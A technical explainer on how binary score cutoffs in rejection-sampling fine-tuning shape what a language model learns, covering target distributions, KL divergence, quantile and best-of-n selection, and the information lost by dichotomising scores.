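# Binary thresholding of graded feedback in supervised fine-tuning: how the cutoff shapes what a model learns

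## How scores become a training set

Binary thresholding uses graded feedback to select training data for language models. A developer collects responses from a model, gives each one a numeric score, discards those below a chosen cutoff, and trains a model to imitate the rest. The remaining responses form the accepted set, and differences in their scores have no effect on training.

The training itself is supervised fine-tuning, or SFT: further training that raises the probability a model gives to a set of example responses. A language model writes one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and at every position it gives a probability to each possible next token. The product of those probabilities along a response is the probability of the whole response. SFT pushes down the negative logarithm of that number, which is the loss:

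loss(y) = −log π(y | x) = −Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, y the response, yₜ its t-th token, and π the probability under the model being trained. The loss is 0.69 for a response with probability 0.5 and 4.6 for one with probability 0.01. The formula has no term for quality, so any judgment of quality has to be made earlier, when the examples are chosen.

### From samples to an accepted set

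Rejection-sampling fine-tuning chooses its training examples by score. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the steps. Developers pick prompts, often ones left over from an earlier round of SFT, and have the starting model write several responses to each. They score every response with a reward model, a model trained to predict how people would score it. They then run ordinary SFT on the highest-scoring responses. Many developers repeat the cycle, using the improved model to write the next batch.

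Filtering discards most of the responses the model generates. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) points out that generating ten candidates for each of 100,000 prompts means producing a million responses to get 100,000 training examples.

The model that writes the samples can differ from the one that learns from them. *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) collects candidates from several models. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), which describes a vision-language model for robots, takes its samples from a model trained with reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward). It then fine-tunes an older checkpoint, because reinforcement learning had made the sampling model's outputs less varied.

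With a cutoff c and a score sᵢ for each response yᵢ, the loss becomes

L = −(1/K) Σᵢ 1[sᵢ ≥ c] · log π(yᵢ | xᵢ)

The indicator 1[sᵢ ≥ c] equals 1 when the score reaches the cutoff and 0 when it doesn't. K is the number of accepted responses, and dividing it by the number of responses sampled gives the acceptance rate, p. The score affects the weight only through this indicator. Suppose a judge, meaning a language model that scores responses against written criteria, gives grades from 1 to 5, and the cutoff is 4. Responses graded 4 or 5 each have weight 1/K, and the rest have weight zero.

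*Unified Text-Image Generation with Weakness-Targeted Post-Training* (2026) spells this out for a model that generates text and images together. The cutoff there was 0.5 on an automatic quality score, "with all retained samples weighted equally", and 204,181 of 357,300 samples passed, an acceptance rate of 57.1%. A sample at 0.51 counted exactly as much as one at 0.99. (Score-weighted fine-tuning replaces the 0 or 1 with a number that grows with the score.)

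### Where the grades come from

Grading responses by hand is slow and expensive, so developers more often train a reward model on human comparisons. In *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) trained one to predict which of two responses a person would prefer. They turned its output into a score by comparing each response with a fixed baseline and taking the log-odds of a win. An even chance of beating the baseline gives a score of 0, and a 73% chance gives a score of about 1. The model's predictions matched people's preferences in 73.23% of held-out comparisons for summaries and 69.75% for assistant dialogue, so the scores are noisy even before a cutoff is applied.

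Judges are the other common source of scores. In *CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for preparing training data, a judge rates each response on qualities such as helpfulness, honesty and depth, and the overall score is the mean of these ratings. The user sets the cutoff; the printed example uses 0.7 and averages four qualities. If each runs from 0 to 1, a response with full marks on three qualities and a zero for honesty averages 0.75 and passes. Li and colleagues use a rubric, a longer checklist in which each criterion has a weight. The score is the total weight of the criteria a response meets, divided by the maximum. Even a strong open model, Qwen3-235B, averages only about 0.6 on these rubrics, so a cutoff of 0.7 would be much stricter there than it appears.

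Some tasks have a reference answer and still allow partial credit. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* scores its robot model's attempts to point at an object as 1 − d/200, where d is the distance from the target, with a minimum of zero. It scores attempts to put steps in order by the share of the reference sequence that the model reproduces in the right order, and it sets a separate cutoff for each type of task. If the cutoff for pointing were 0.5, a point 99 units from the target would pass just as a direct hit would, while a point 101 units away would fail.

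A right-or-wrong check is simpler because it has only two possible scores, so nobody has to choose a cutoff. *Aryabhata* (2025), which describes a mathematics model for an Indian entrance exam, sampled four solutions to each question and kept those whose final answer matched the known one. That left about 350,000 solutions to roughly 100,000 questions. Some developers reduce a finer scale to pass or fail by requiring full marks, as in *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), which describes a weather-reporting agent. There the smaller of two models earned full credit, with the required tool call, in 31.7% of its attempts and the larger in 55.0%, so the same cutoff can keep very different fractions of attempts from different models.

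### Absolute, quantile, best-of-n

In the plain sense, a cutoff is absolute, meaning that one fixed score applies to all prompts and rounds. A quantile cutoff keeps a fixed top fraction of the samples, whatever their scores. Best-of-n selection keeps only the highest-scored of n responses to each prompt. The same name also covers picking the best answer at the time of use, without training. For example, two prompts, A and B, might each have four responses graded from 1 to 5.

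| Response | Grade | Absolute cutoff of 4 | Quantile cutoff, top half | Best of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 5 | in | in | in |
| A2 | 4 | in | in | out |
| A3 | 4 | in | in | out |
| A4 | 2 | out | out | out |
| B1 | 3 | out | in | in |
| B2 | 2 | out | out | out |
| B3 | 1 | out | out | out |
| B4 | 1 | out | out | out |

The absolute cutoff accepts three responses and removes prompt B from training. The top half has four places, so it includes B1, a middling answer that ranks fourth. Best-of-4 also keeps B1 but rejects two better answers to prompt A.

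If the prompts get harder and every grade above 1 falls by one, the absolute cutoff accepts only one response. The quantile cutoff still accepts four, with grades of 4, 3, 3 and 2, and best-of-4 still accepts two. An absolute cutoff fixes the standard and lets the size of the training set vary, while the other two fix the size and let the standard vary. Coarse grades can also make the quantile rule split tied responses. The top quarter of the original eight, for example, would include only one of the two 4s.

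A quantile cutoff over the whole batch can also drop some prompts entirely. Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four responses each, and selects the five highest-scoring responses overall. One prompt ends up with two responses in the training set and another with none.

In practice, developers mix the rules. *From Clicks to Preference* (2025), on suggesting queries to users, uses a reward model to rank 50 candidates for each context and keeps the three best distinct ones, with no minimum score. Li and colleagues apply a cutoff first, then keep the best candidate that passes for each prompt and drop the prompt if none does. *Learning Better Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs* (2026) scores written rationales by how much they improve the prediction of the right item, and keeps the best one only if its score is above zero, the point at which a rationale starts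 to help.

*GraphForge* (2026), on agents that do office work, uses a much higher cutoff. It collected up to four attempts at each of 2,000 tasks and kept the best attempt at each task if a judge scored it above 0.95. After further filters, 462 examples remained. To test whether the judge's ranking helped, it also trained a second model on a random eligible attempt at each of the same 462 tasks. On one benchmark, training on the judge's picks brought gains of 4.0 points in both of two test set-ups, compared with 1.1 and 2.8 points for the random picks. On another, the differences were too noisy to show which was better. Both models trained on tasks where at least one attempt had scored above 0.95, so the comparison tests the choice of attempt within a task but not the cutoff.

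### Rejection sampling, old and new

The name comes from statistics. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, credit the original technique to John von Neumann in 1951. It solves a specific problem: how to draw samples from a target distribution q when the only samples available come from another distribution, here the starting model π₀. Draw a response y and accept it with probability

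q(y) / (M · π₀(y))

where M is a constant large enough that this fraction never exceeds 1. A random number between 0 and 1 settles each case. The accepted samples follow q exactly. The price is waste, since a target far from the starting model needs a large M and almost everything fails.

Liu and colleagues apply the technique to language models in von Neumann's original form. Their target is the distribution that best trades reward against KL divergence, a measure of how far a model's responses have moved from the starting model's. A parameter β sets the weight on KL divergence. A response with reward r is accepted with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest reward among the remaining candidates. If the five grades are the rewards, β is 1 and r_max is 5, then a 5 is always accepted, a 4 is accepted 37% of the time, a 3 about 14%, a 2 about 5% and a 1 about 2%. The training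 set therefore favours 5s over 4s and still includes a few poor responses.

Rejection sampling as practiced in fine-tuning does not use a random draw to decide which responses to accept. Liu and colleagues show that as β approaches zero, only the top response is kept. Anthropic and the makers of Llama 2, Meta's 2023 chat model, used "rejection sampling" to mean this limiting case. Xiong and colleagues warn that many papers use the term for best-of-n. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) prints the classical algorithm, including its random number, on the same page as a remark that in practice the outcome reward directly determines acceptance. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) still uses the term in its classical sense, accepting samples with a computed probability so that the accepted samples match its target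 exactly.

A plain cutoff fits the old definition of rejection sampling for one target distribution q, the starting model's distribution π₀ with everything below the cutoff removed. The ratio q/π₀ is then the same for every response that passes and zero for the rest, so the acceptance probabilities are 1 and 0 and no random draw is needed to decide which responses to keep.

Lambert traces the practice from OpenAI's WebGPT in 2021 through Anthropic's "Helpful and Harmless" assistant in 2022 to Llama 2, and calls it one of the "most widely used yet least documented" methods in the field. RAFT and ReST, both from 2023, apply it repeatedly. Later theoretical work includes *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025), which defines a general acceptance function that rises with the reward and includes RAFT, best-of-n and top-K selection as special cases.

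### A current pipeline

Developers now often use the method between rounds of reinforcement learning. *EvolveSearch* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) trains a web-searching agent this way. In each round, the agent makes 16 attempts at each of 8,000 questions. An attempt earns half a point for following the required format and half a point for an answer that a judge accepts, but a format error reduces the total to zero. Among attempts that score at least 0.7, *EvolveSearch* keeps the one with the most searches for each question. It then builds the training set from the 2,000 kept attempts with the most searches, including those from earlier rounds. SFT starts from the original base model and averages the loss over only the tokens the agent wrote, excluding the text of the search results. The next round of reinforcement learning follows.

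After three rounds, the agent averaged 76.2% on four benchmarks that resembled its training questions and 53.7% on three that didn't. Reinforcement learning alone reached 73.8% and 53.2% over the same three rounds, so the agent had a modest advantage on the similar benchmarks and almost no advantage on the others. Zhang and colleagues report that each of their filters contributes.

The reward in this pipeline can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, so any cutoff above 0.5 would select the same attempts as the 0.7 cutoff. One variant replaces the judge with F1, a measure of word overlap with the reference answer that runs from 0 to 1. If that variant kept the 0.7 cutoff, an F1 of 0.4 was enough to pass.

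*EmbodiedMind* (2026) also uses the binary label to select prompts. After converting continuous rewards into correct or incorrect, it sorts the prompts by how many attempts were correct. It removes prompts with no correct attempts and keeps those with only correct attempts in a limited proportion.

Three criticisms of thresholding follow from the filtered loss. First, thresholding discards information. Under the absolute cutoff of 4, the loss stays the same if the 5 among the eight grades becomes a 4, or if every rejected response is regraded as a 1. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* objects that the model's recurring errors in rejected samples bring no explicit penalty. Second, the result depends on the cutoff. A cutoff of 5 accepts one response, a cutoff of 4 accepts three responses to one prompt, and a cutoff of 3 accepts four responses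 to two prompts. Third, SFT pulls the model toward the accepted set as a whole rather than toward its best response. With the cutoff at 4, the accepted grades average 4.33, and a model that imitated the set perfectly would produce responses graded 4 twice as often as responses graded 5.

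## What the model learns to imitate

The claim that SFT pulls a model toward its accepted set as a whole concerns where the filtered loss reaches its minimum. For a single prompt, a few lines of algebra are enough to find this minimum. Lambert remarks that there is no canonical explanation of why rejection sampling works so well, and the algebra gives at least part of one.

### The target distribution

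Let the starting model π₀ write a very large number of responses to one prompt, and let a fraction p of them reach the cutoff c. The accepted set then follows q, the target distribution for which a plain cutoff is classical rejection sampling:

q(y) = π₀(y) / p if s(y) ≥ c, and q(y) = 0 otherwise

where s(y) is the score of y. Dividing by p makes the probabilities add up to 1 again. The filtered loss is now the average of −log π(y) over draws from q, and it splits into two parts:

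L = −Σ q(y) log π(y) = H(q) + KL(q ‖ π)

H(q), the entropy of q, measures how varied the accepted responses are, and training can't change it. KL(q ‖ π), the KL divergence between q and the trained model π, is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the loss is lowest when π = q. A perfectly trained model therefore reproduces the starting model's distribution, restricted to the accepted responses and rescaled to sum to one.

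The rescaling multiplies the probability of every accepted response by the same factor, 1/p. If p is 0.3 and two accepted responses had probabilities of 0.06 and 0.02 before training, their probabilities rise to 0.20 and about 0.067. The ratio stays at 3 to 1 even if the rarer response had the higher score.

*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) gives a more general version of this identity, in which each positively rewarded response counts in proportion to its reward. A plain cutoff is the special case where all positive rewards equal 1. The paper also points out that leaving out negative examples makes training stable. The filtered loss can never fall below H(q), whereas a loss that also pushed down the probability of bad responses could fall forever, because the logarithm of a probability has no lower limit as the probability approaches zero.

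Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, start from the target distribution instead of the loss. They work with a verifier that marks answers right or wrong, and propose that the ideal model is the starting model with its wrong answers removed and the relative probabilities of its right answers unchanged. Of all the distributions that only ever produce right answers, this one is the closest to the starting model in KL divergence. The proof is short. If r is any distribution over accepted responses only, then

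KL(r ‖ π₀) = KL(r ‖ q) + log(1/p)

and the right-hand side is smallest when r = q. The formula also gives the distance the model moves, log(1/p) nats. A cutoff that 10% of samples pass moves the model by 2.30 nats, and no other way of guaranteeing a pass would move it less.

The derivation assumes unlimited data, a model flexible enough to represent q, and training that reaches the minimum loss. With only K accepted examples, a model that reached the exact minimum would give each one probability 1/K, which is memorisation. The result therefore describes practice only as far as the model generalises from its examples. The derivation also assumes that the developer samples candidates at temperature 1, where each token comes up with exactly the probability the model gives it. At a lower temperature, the sharper sampling distribution replaces π₀. Each prompt has its own q and p, and a prompt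 where nothing passes has no target.

### Five grades and a bell curve

Suppose a starting model's responses to a prompt score 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 with probabilities 0.10, 0.20, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10, so the mean score is 3.0. The table shows the distribution the model learns under each cutoff, assuming a perfect fit.

| Cutoff | Acceptance rate | Learned shares | Mean score | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
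| none | 100% | as before | 3.00 | 0 |
| 3 | 70% | 57% 3s, 29% 4s, 14% 5s | 3.57 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 30% | 67% 4s, 33% 5s | 4.33 | 1.20 |
| 5 | 10% | all 5s | 5.00 | 2.30 |

The trained model's expected score is the mean of the accepted set, which falls between the cutoff and the highest score unless only the highest score passes. With the cutoff at 4, training raises the share of 5s from 10% of responses to 33%, but it multiplies the share of 4s by the same factor, so 4s still outnumber 5s two to one.

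Many reward models produce continuous scores, and a normal distribution is a convenient approximation of them. If the cutoff is z standard deviations above the starting mean, the mean score of the accepted responses is φ(z)/p standard deviations above the starting mean, where φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at the cutoff and p is the fraction of responses accepted.

| Acceptance rate | Cutoff (standard deviations) | Gain in mean score (standard deviations) | KL divergence (nats) |
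|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| 20% | 0.84 | 1.40 | 1.61 |
| 10% | 1.28 | 1.76 | 2.30 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 2.67 | 4.61 |

Discarding the worse half of the samples raises the accepted mean by 0.80 standard deviations. Accepting only the top 1% instead of the top 10% raises it by 0.91, but requires ten times as many samples to fill a training set of the same size. The accepted mean also gets closer to the cutoff as the cutoff rises. It lies 0.80 standard deviations above the cutoff at 50% but only 0.34 above it at 1%, because most responses that pass a very high cutoff pass it narrowly.

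### A cutoff as a reward

The trade-off between reward and KL divergence that Liu and colleagues sample from is also the usual objective of reinforcement learning for language models. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* proves that fine-tuning on accepted samples has an objective of the same form, with a different reward. The result is part of GRAFT (generalised rejection sampling fine-tuning), a framework built for image and molecule generators, but it holds for any model that samples from a distribution.

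The target is the distribution π that maximises

E[r̂(y)] − α · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where r̂ is the reward and α is the weight on KL divergence, written β earlier. A standard calculation gives the solution: π(y) is proportional to π₀(y) · exp(r̂(y)/α). Accepted samples, by Bayes' rule, have a distribution proportional to π₀(y) times the probability of accepting y. The two distributions coincide if

r̂(y)/α = log(probability of accepting y)

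A hard absolute cutoff accepts y with probability 1 or 0, so the reshaped reward is 0 at or above the cutoff and minus infinity below it. Fine-tuning on 4s and 5s therefore has the same target as reinforcement learning with a reward of 0 for both grades and an infinite penalty for anything lower. If the raw grades were the reward and α were 1, the solution would contain about 1.4 times as many 5s as 4s, whereas the cutoff produces half as many 5s as 4s. Under a cutoff, α has no effect because multiplying 0 or minus infinity by a positive number changes nothing, so the cutoff is the only setting left to adjust.

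Rules that keep the top K of M samples have a smoother reward, because whether a response gets in depends on what else is in the batch. Let F be the fraction of the starting model's responses that score below y, and assume that no two responses tie. The response gets in if fewer than K of the other M − 1 samples beat it, so

r̂(y)/α = log Σₖ C(M−1, k) · F^(M−1−k) · (1−F)^k, summed over k from 0 to K−1

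where C(M−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from M − 1. If K equals M, everything gets in, the reward is 0 throughout and the model has no reason to change. If K is 1, which is best-of-n selection, the formula reduces to (M−1) log F. (The paper prints M log F there, which looks like a slip.) Keeping the winner of each pair gives log F.

In a batch of four, a response at the 25th percentile has a 16% chance of being kept if the rule keeps the top two, and a 2% chance if it keeps only the best. At the 90th percentile, the chances are 97% and 73%. A quantile cutoff on a small batch therefore keeps some weak responses that happened to be batched with weaker ones. It also favors the better responses among the good ones, whereas an absolute cutoff treats all responses above it the same. As the batch grows with the fraction kept, K/M, held fixed, the curve of selection probability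 against percentile steepens into a step, and the quantile rule becomes an absolute cutoff at the matching percentile.

The reward above a cutoff can also depend on something other than the score. For molecule generation, GRAFT accepts only one copy of each valid structure. A valid molecule's reward therefore falls as its duplicates become more common, and the training set keeps more of its variety.

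### How much the average costs

The accepted responses can't have a lower mean score than the starting model's responses. The starting mean is a weighted average of the accepted and rejected means, which with the cutoff at 4 is 0.3 × 4.33 + 0.7 × 2.43 = 3.0. Every accepted response scores higher than every rejected one, so the accepted mean is above the starting mean unless every response passes, in which case the two are equal. This is guaranteed only for the score the filter used. If that score is a noisy measure of quality, quality itself rises by less.

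The size of the gain depends on how widely the starting model's scores vary. If σ is their standard deviation, the gain in the mean can't exceed

σ · √((1−p)/p)

In the five-grade example, σ is 1.10. With a cutoff of 4, the limit on the gain is 1.67 points and the actual gain is 1.33. If a model's responses all scored 3, it would gain nothing from any cutoff they could pass.

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, prove a similar result for comparisons. Draw two responses from the starting model, ask which is better, and fine-tune on the winners. Define a(y) as the average probability that y beats a fresh response from the starting model. The trained model's win rate against the starting model is then

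win rate = 0.5 + 2 · Var[a(y)]

with the variance taken over the starting model's responses and averaged over prompts. The reasoning for one prompt takes two steps. Because a(y) averages 0.5 over the starting model's own responses, the winners have the distribution 2 · π₀(y) · a(y). The win rate is the average of a(y) over that distribution, or 2 · E[a(y)²], and since E[a(y)²] is the variance plus 0.25, the formula follows.

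Suppose that the higher of two grades always wins and a coin toss settles ties. Responses with grades of 1 to 5 then beat a fresh response 5%, 20%, 50%, 80% and 95% of the time, respectively. The variance of these win rates across responses is 0.0765, so training on winners gives a win rate of 65.3%. If there were no ties, the variance would be 1/12 and the win rate two thirds. If people liked all the responses equally, the variance would be zero and training on winners would leave the win rate at 50%.

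Two thirds is a low ceiling for a method that people use to make models better, but it comes from the weakness of the filter. Half of all responses win their comparison, so keeping winners is a lenient rule. Zhang and Ranganath also prove a version for any filter:

win rate = 0.5 + Cov(chance of passing, a(y)) / (average chance of passing)

For an absolute cutoff, the average chance of passing is p. In the five-grade example, the win rate is 65% with the cutoff at 3, 85% at 4 and 95% at 5. When scores have no ties and the higher one always wins, the covariance formula reduces to 1 − p/2 for any distribution shape, so a cutoff that 10% of responses pass also gives a 95% win rate. In each of these cases the model imitates an average, which the developer selects by setting the cutoff.

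The win rate, like the mean, depends on the whole distribution, and a lower SFT loss doesn't always mean a higher win rate. A model that fits the 4s in its accepted set a little better and the 5s a little worse could have a lower loss but give worse responses on average. Zhang and Ranganath consider this a theoretical defect of SFT. Another defect they identify is that the model with the lowest possible SFT loss generally doesn't have the highest possible win rate. They rank reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) above SFT on both points.

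Their experiments show how much the theoretical ranking matters in practice. They fine-tuned Pythia-2.8b, a small open model, on two sets of assistant conversations, OpenAssistant and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. A separate judge model labelled the preferences and later measured the win rates. On OpenAssistant, SFT's win rates matched the formula's prediction, while RLHF's fell well below what its target distribution implied. In theory, RLHF should win more often as its KL penalty shrinks. Its measured win rate rose from 58.5% with the strongest of four penalties to 66.7% with the next strongest, but then fell to 64.0% and 62.1% as the penalty weakened further.

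Replacing the learned reward model with the judge itself didn't close the gap. Across the variants Zhang and Ranganath tried, the final training loss predicted the win rate better than any choice about the objective. They conclude that RLHF has the better target but SFT is easier to optimise. The match for SFT is good evidence that training reaches the target distribution on a model of this size. It provides little evidence about human preferences, because the same judge labelled the training data and graded the results.

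### When the fit is imperfect

When a model can't represent q exactly, the form of the loss determines how the model differs from q. KL(q ‖ π) becomes very large if the trained model gives almost no probability to a response that is common in the accepted set. Probability on rejected responses increases the divergence only by leaving less for accepted ones. Statisticians call this divergence forward KL and describe it as mass-covering. A model that minimises it tends to keep producing every kind of accepted response, along with some rejected ones. In the five-grade example with a cutoff of 4, the trained model would still produce some 3s, and the mean grade would be below 4.33.

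Reinforcement learning with a verifier minimises the reverse divergence, KL(π ‖ q), or a closely related objective. This heavily penalises responses outside the accepted set but adds little penalty when the model leaves out whole groups of acceptable responses. Kruszewski and colleagues show that the target distribution of reinforcement learning approaches q as the KL penalty in the reward shrinks to zero. Fine-tuning on responses above a cutoff and reinforcement learning can therefore have almost the same target distribution but produce different models.

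To measure the difference, they trained a 7-billion-parameter theorem prover on about 10,000 problems in Lean, a programming language that automatically checks mathematical proofs. Their method has a parameter α (unrelated to GRAFT's α) that moves the loss from forward KL at 0 to reverse KL at 1. They measured how often a single attempt at a held-out problem succeeded, and how often at least one of 256 attempts did. With α near 1, the model matched standard reinforcement learning on single attempts. With α at 0.25, it solved the most problems in 256 attempts and still did considerably better than the starting model on single attempts.

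A model trained with GRPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning method, did far better than the starting model when each had one attempt, but worse when each had 16. On one problem the authors examined closely, the GRPO-trained model wrote the same proof 16 times. They attribute the loss of variety to the divergence, not to the target, which contains every correct proof the starting model could write.

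The paper also shows that its method becomes ordinary rejection-sampling fine-tuning when α is 0 and all the samples come from the starting model. In the experiment, though, samples came from the model as it trained, so the result for α = 0.25 is indirect evidence about a plain cutoff. It still supports the view that forward KL preserves variety but loses some precision.

### Sampling below temperature 1

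A trained model can beat the average of its training data if the developer changes how it picks tokens. Sampling at a temperature τ raises each token's probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results. At a temperature of 0.5, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. As τ approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most probable token.

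In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) study models trained on the work of many people with different levels of skill. At temperature 1, a perfectly fitted model reproduces the average of those people's distributions. Its expected reward is therefore the average of theirs, which can't exceed that of the best person. They also prove that a low enough temperature makes the model outperform the best person if and only if greedy decoding, which always chooses the most probable answer, would do so. Greedy decoding amounts to a majority vote, which cancels mistakes that different people make in different places.

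Zhang and colleagues tested this with chess models trained to predict the next move in games from the website Lichess. One model was trained only on games between players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two played at a rating of roughly 1500, well above anyone in their training data, while the third played no better than the players in its data. Zhang and colleagues suggest that stronger players differ less in their moves, so a vote among them has fewer scattered errors to cancel. The moves in the stronger dataset were indeed less varied. For the model trained on players up to 1000, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per position, but most of the improvement came from a small number of positions.

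Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, found a larger effect in an artificial setting. They invented a network of facts about fictional people and places, and simulated experts who each knew a fixed share of it and made independent mistakes about the rest. They then fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on what the experts wrote. With 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly under greedy decoding, but at temperature 1 its accuracy stayed near that of a single expert. A fifth of the experts gave the right answer to a typical question and the wrong answers varied, so the right answer was usually the most common one. The effect depends on that variation, because if most experts share a misconception, the most common answer is wrong and greedy decoding reproduces it.

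Neither experiment filtered its data by a score for each response, but the same mechanism applies to an accepted set. In the five-grade example with a cutoff of 4, suppose the 5s are all the same response and the 4s are ten different responses, each with its own small flaw. The model learns a probability of 1/3 for the 5 and 1/15 for each of the 4s, so always choosing the most probable response gives a score of 5. If the 4s were all the same flawed response, its probability would be 2/3, and this method would always give a 4, below the model's average of 4.33 at temperature 1.

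The filter has a limited effect on which response is most probable. It multiplies the probabilities of all accepted responses by the same factor, so their order doesn't change. In a perfectly fitted model, the starting model's most probable response therefore remains the most probable unless it fails the cutoff, in which case the most probable response that passes replaces it. Greedy decoding follows this pattern only approximately, because it chooses one token at a time and doesn't always find the most probable whole response. A developer who samples the starting model at temperature 1 and the trained model greedily will credit the cutoff with some improvement that greedy decoding would have brought without any training.

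## What information the cutoff discards

After training on responses selected by a plain cutoff, a perfectly fitted model still ranks the accepted responses as the starting model did. The scores could have been used to change that ranking, but the cutoff reduced each score to a yes or a no.

Suppose a judge scores three responses 3.9, 4.1 and 5.0. A cutoff at 4 puts the 4.1 and 5.0 responses in the same category despite their 0.9-point gap, but separates the 3.9 and 4.1 responses, which are only 0.2 points apart.

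The cutoff discards three kinds of information here. The first is the order among the accepted responses, so the model gets no signal that the 5.0 is the better example. The second is each score's distance from the cutoff. A near miss at 3.9 is dropped just like gibberish at 1.0, and a 4.1 that barely passed is treated the same as a 5.0. The third is the content of the rejected responses, which contribute no gradient.

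Psychologists are familiar with the first two problems. *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables* (MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues, 2002) places four people, A to D, along a bell curve of scores and splits the curve at the median. B and C have similar scores but fall on opposite sides of the split, so they are counted as different. A and B are further apart but fall on the same side, so they are counted as equal. The gap between the two extremes, A and D, becomes the same size as the gap between B and C.

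Losing the content of rejected responses is specific to fine-tuning, and it matters only because data are limited. The starting model's distribution is a mixture of the accepted and rejected distributions, so someone who knew the starting distribution, the accepted distribution and the acceptance rate exactly could calculate the rejected distribution by subtraction. In practice, the model trains on a few accepted examples per prompt and has to generalise from them.

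Take two solutions to an arithmetic problem that share every step except the final number, which is right in one and wrong in the other. If the model gives the shared steps a probability of 0.2 and each ending 0.5, each solution has a probability of 0.10. Suppose some training on the right solution raises the shared steps to 0.3 and the right ending to 0.6. The right solution is now at 0.18, but the wrong one has risen too, from 0.10 to 0.12. Pushing the wrong solution down at the same time would have offset the pull on the shared steps and left mainly the difference between the endings. (Methods that train on rejected responses do this, at some cost in stability.)

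### Counting the loss in bits

The information lost by thresholding can be measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. The average information in a grade is its entropy, −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, summed over the possible grades. In the five-grade example, this is 2.12 bits per response. The pass-or-fail label carries 0.88 bits at a cutoff of 4 and 0.47 bits at a cutoff of 5.

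The missing bits divide exactly into two parts:

H(grade) = H(label) + p · H(grade | accepted) + (1 − p) · H(grade | rejected)

The middle term is the information about order among the accepted responses, and the last term is the same thing for the rejected ones.

| Cutoff | Bits in the label | Bits lost among accepted | Bits lost among rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.28 | 0.97 |
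| 5 | 0.47 | 0 | 1.65 |

Cutoffs of 3 and 4 produce equally informative labels, because a cutoff of 3 passes 70% of responses and a cutoff of 4 passes 30%. At 3, most of the discarded information is about grade differences among accepted responses. The model goes on to imitate these, so knowing their order could have changed what it learned. At 4, most of it is about differences among rejected responses, which never enter training. A cutoff of 5 discards the most bits but loses no order among the accepted responses, since they all have the same grade. Counting bits is therefore a poor way to choose a cutoff for SFT, though it does show how little information a very strict label gives about a batch.

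*Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which a pass-or-fail reward was applied to answers that a rubric had scored. Only 21 of 6,000 answers earned a reward, all with full marks. Answers that scored 0.92, 0.89 and 0.88 on a normalised scale got nothing. A label with that acceptance rate carries about 0.03 bits per response. The experiment used reinforcement learning on groups of six answers, where a group produces no update if all six fail. Under filtered SFT, the same label would have left 21 training examples.

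Entropy also ignores the distance between grades. It treats them as five unordered categories, so swapping the labels on the 5s and the 1s would leave every figure in the table for a cutoff of 5 unchanged. The correlation between the label and the grade does account for distance, and statisticians have studied it for decades.

### What statisticians found

Turning a graded variable into a high-or-low label is called dichotomisation. Cohen (1983), in *The Cost of Dichotomization*, worked out what it does to a study of two related variables, such as a personality score and a later outcome. If both follow a normal distribution, splitting one of them multiplies their correlation by

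φ(z) / √(p(1 − p))

where φ(z) is again the height of the bell curve at the cutoff and p is the fraction above it. The same expression gives the correlation between the label and the score it came from.

| Fraction above the cutoff | Correlation of label with score | Gain in mean score (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.798 | 0.80 |
| 20% | 0.700 | 1.40 |
| 10% | 0.585 | 1.76 |
| 1% | 0.268 | 2.67 |

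In the five-grade example the correlation is 0.80 with the cutoff at 3 or 4, and 0.61 with the cutoff at 5.

Cohen expressed the loss as an equivalent reduction in sample size. With a true correlation of 0.30 and 80 cases, a standard test has a 78% chance of detecting the relationship. Splitting the scores at the mean lowers that chance to 57%, the same as using the original scores with only 50 cases. The split is therefore equivalent to discarding 30 of the 80 cases, or about 38%. Splitting one standard deviation above the mean, as researchers often do to isolate "clear-cut" cases, is equivalent to discarding about 55%. The top 16% pass that split, which would be an ordinary acceptance rate for a fine-tuning filter.

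MacCallum and colleagues show the effect in a simulated sample of 50. The original scores gave a statistically significant correlation of 0.30, but a median split reduced it to 0.21, which was not significant. They also found that a split can appear to help by chance. When the true correlation was 0.10, splitting raised the correlation in 4,126 of 10,000 samples of 50.

Iacobucci, Posavac and colleagues (2015) defend the median split in *Toward a more nuanced understanding of the statistical properties*, arguing that it is legitimate when a study's explanatory variables are uncorrelated. They accept the factor of 0.798 but say researchers can compensate by collecting more data. McClelland, Lynch and colleagues (2015), in *Median splits, Type II errors, and false–positive consumer psychology*, dispute their reasoning and report technical errors in their simulations. Iacobucci and her colleagues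 maintained their position in a reply, *The median split* (2015).

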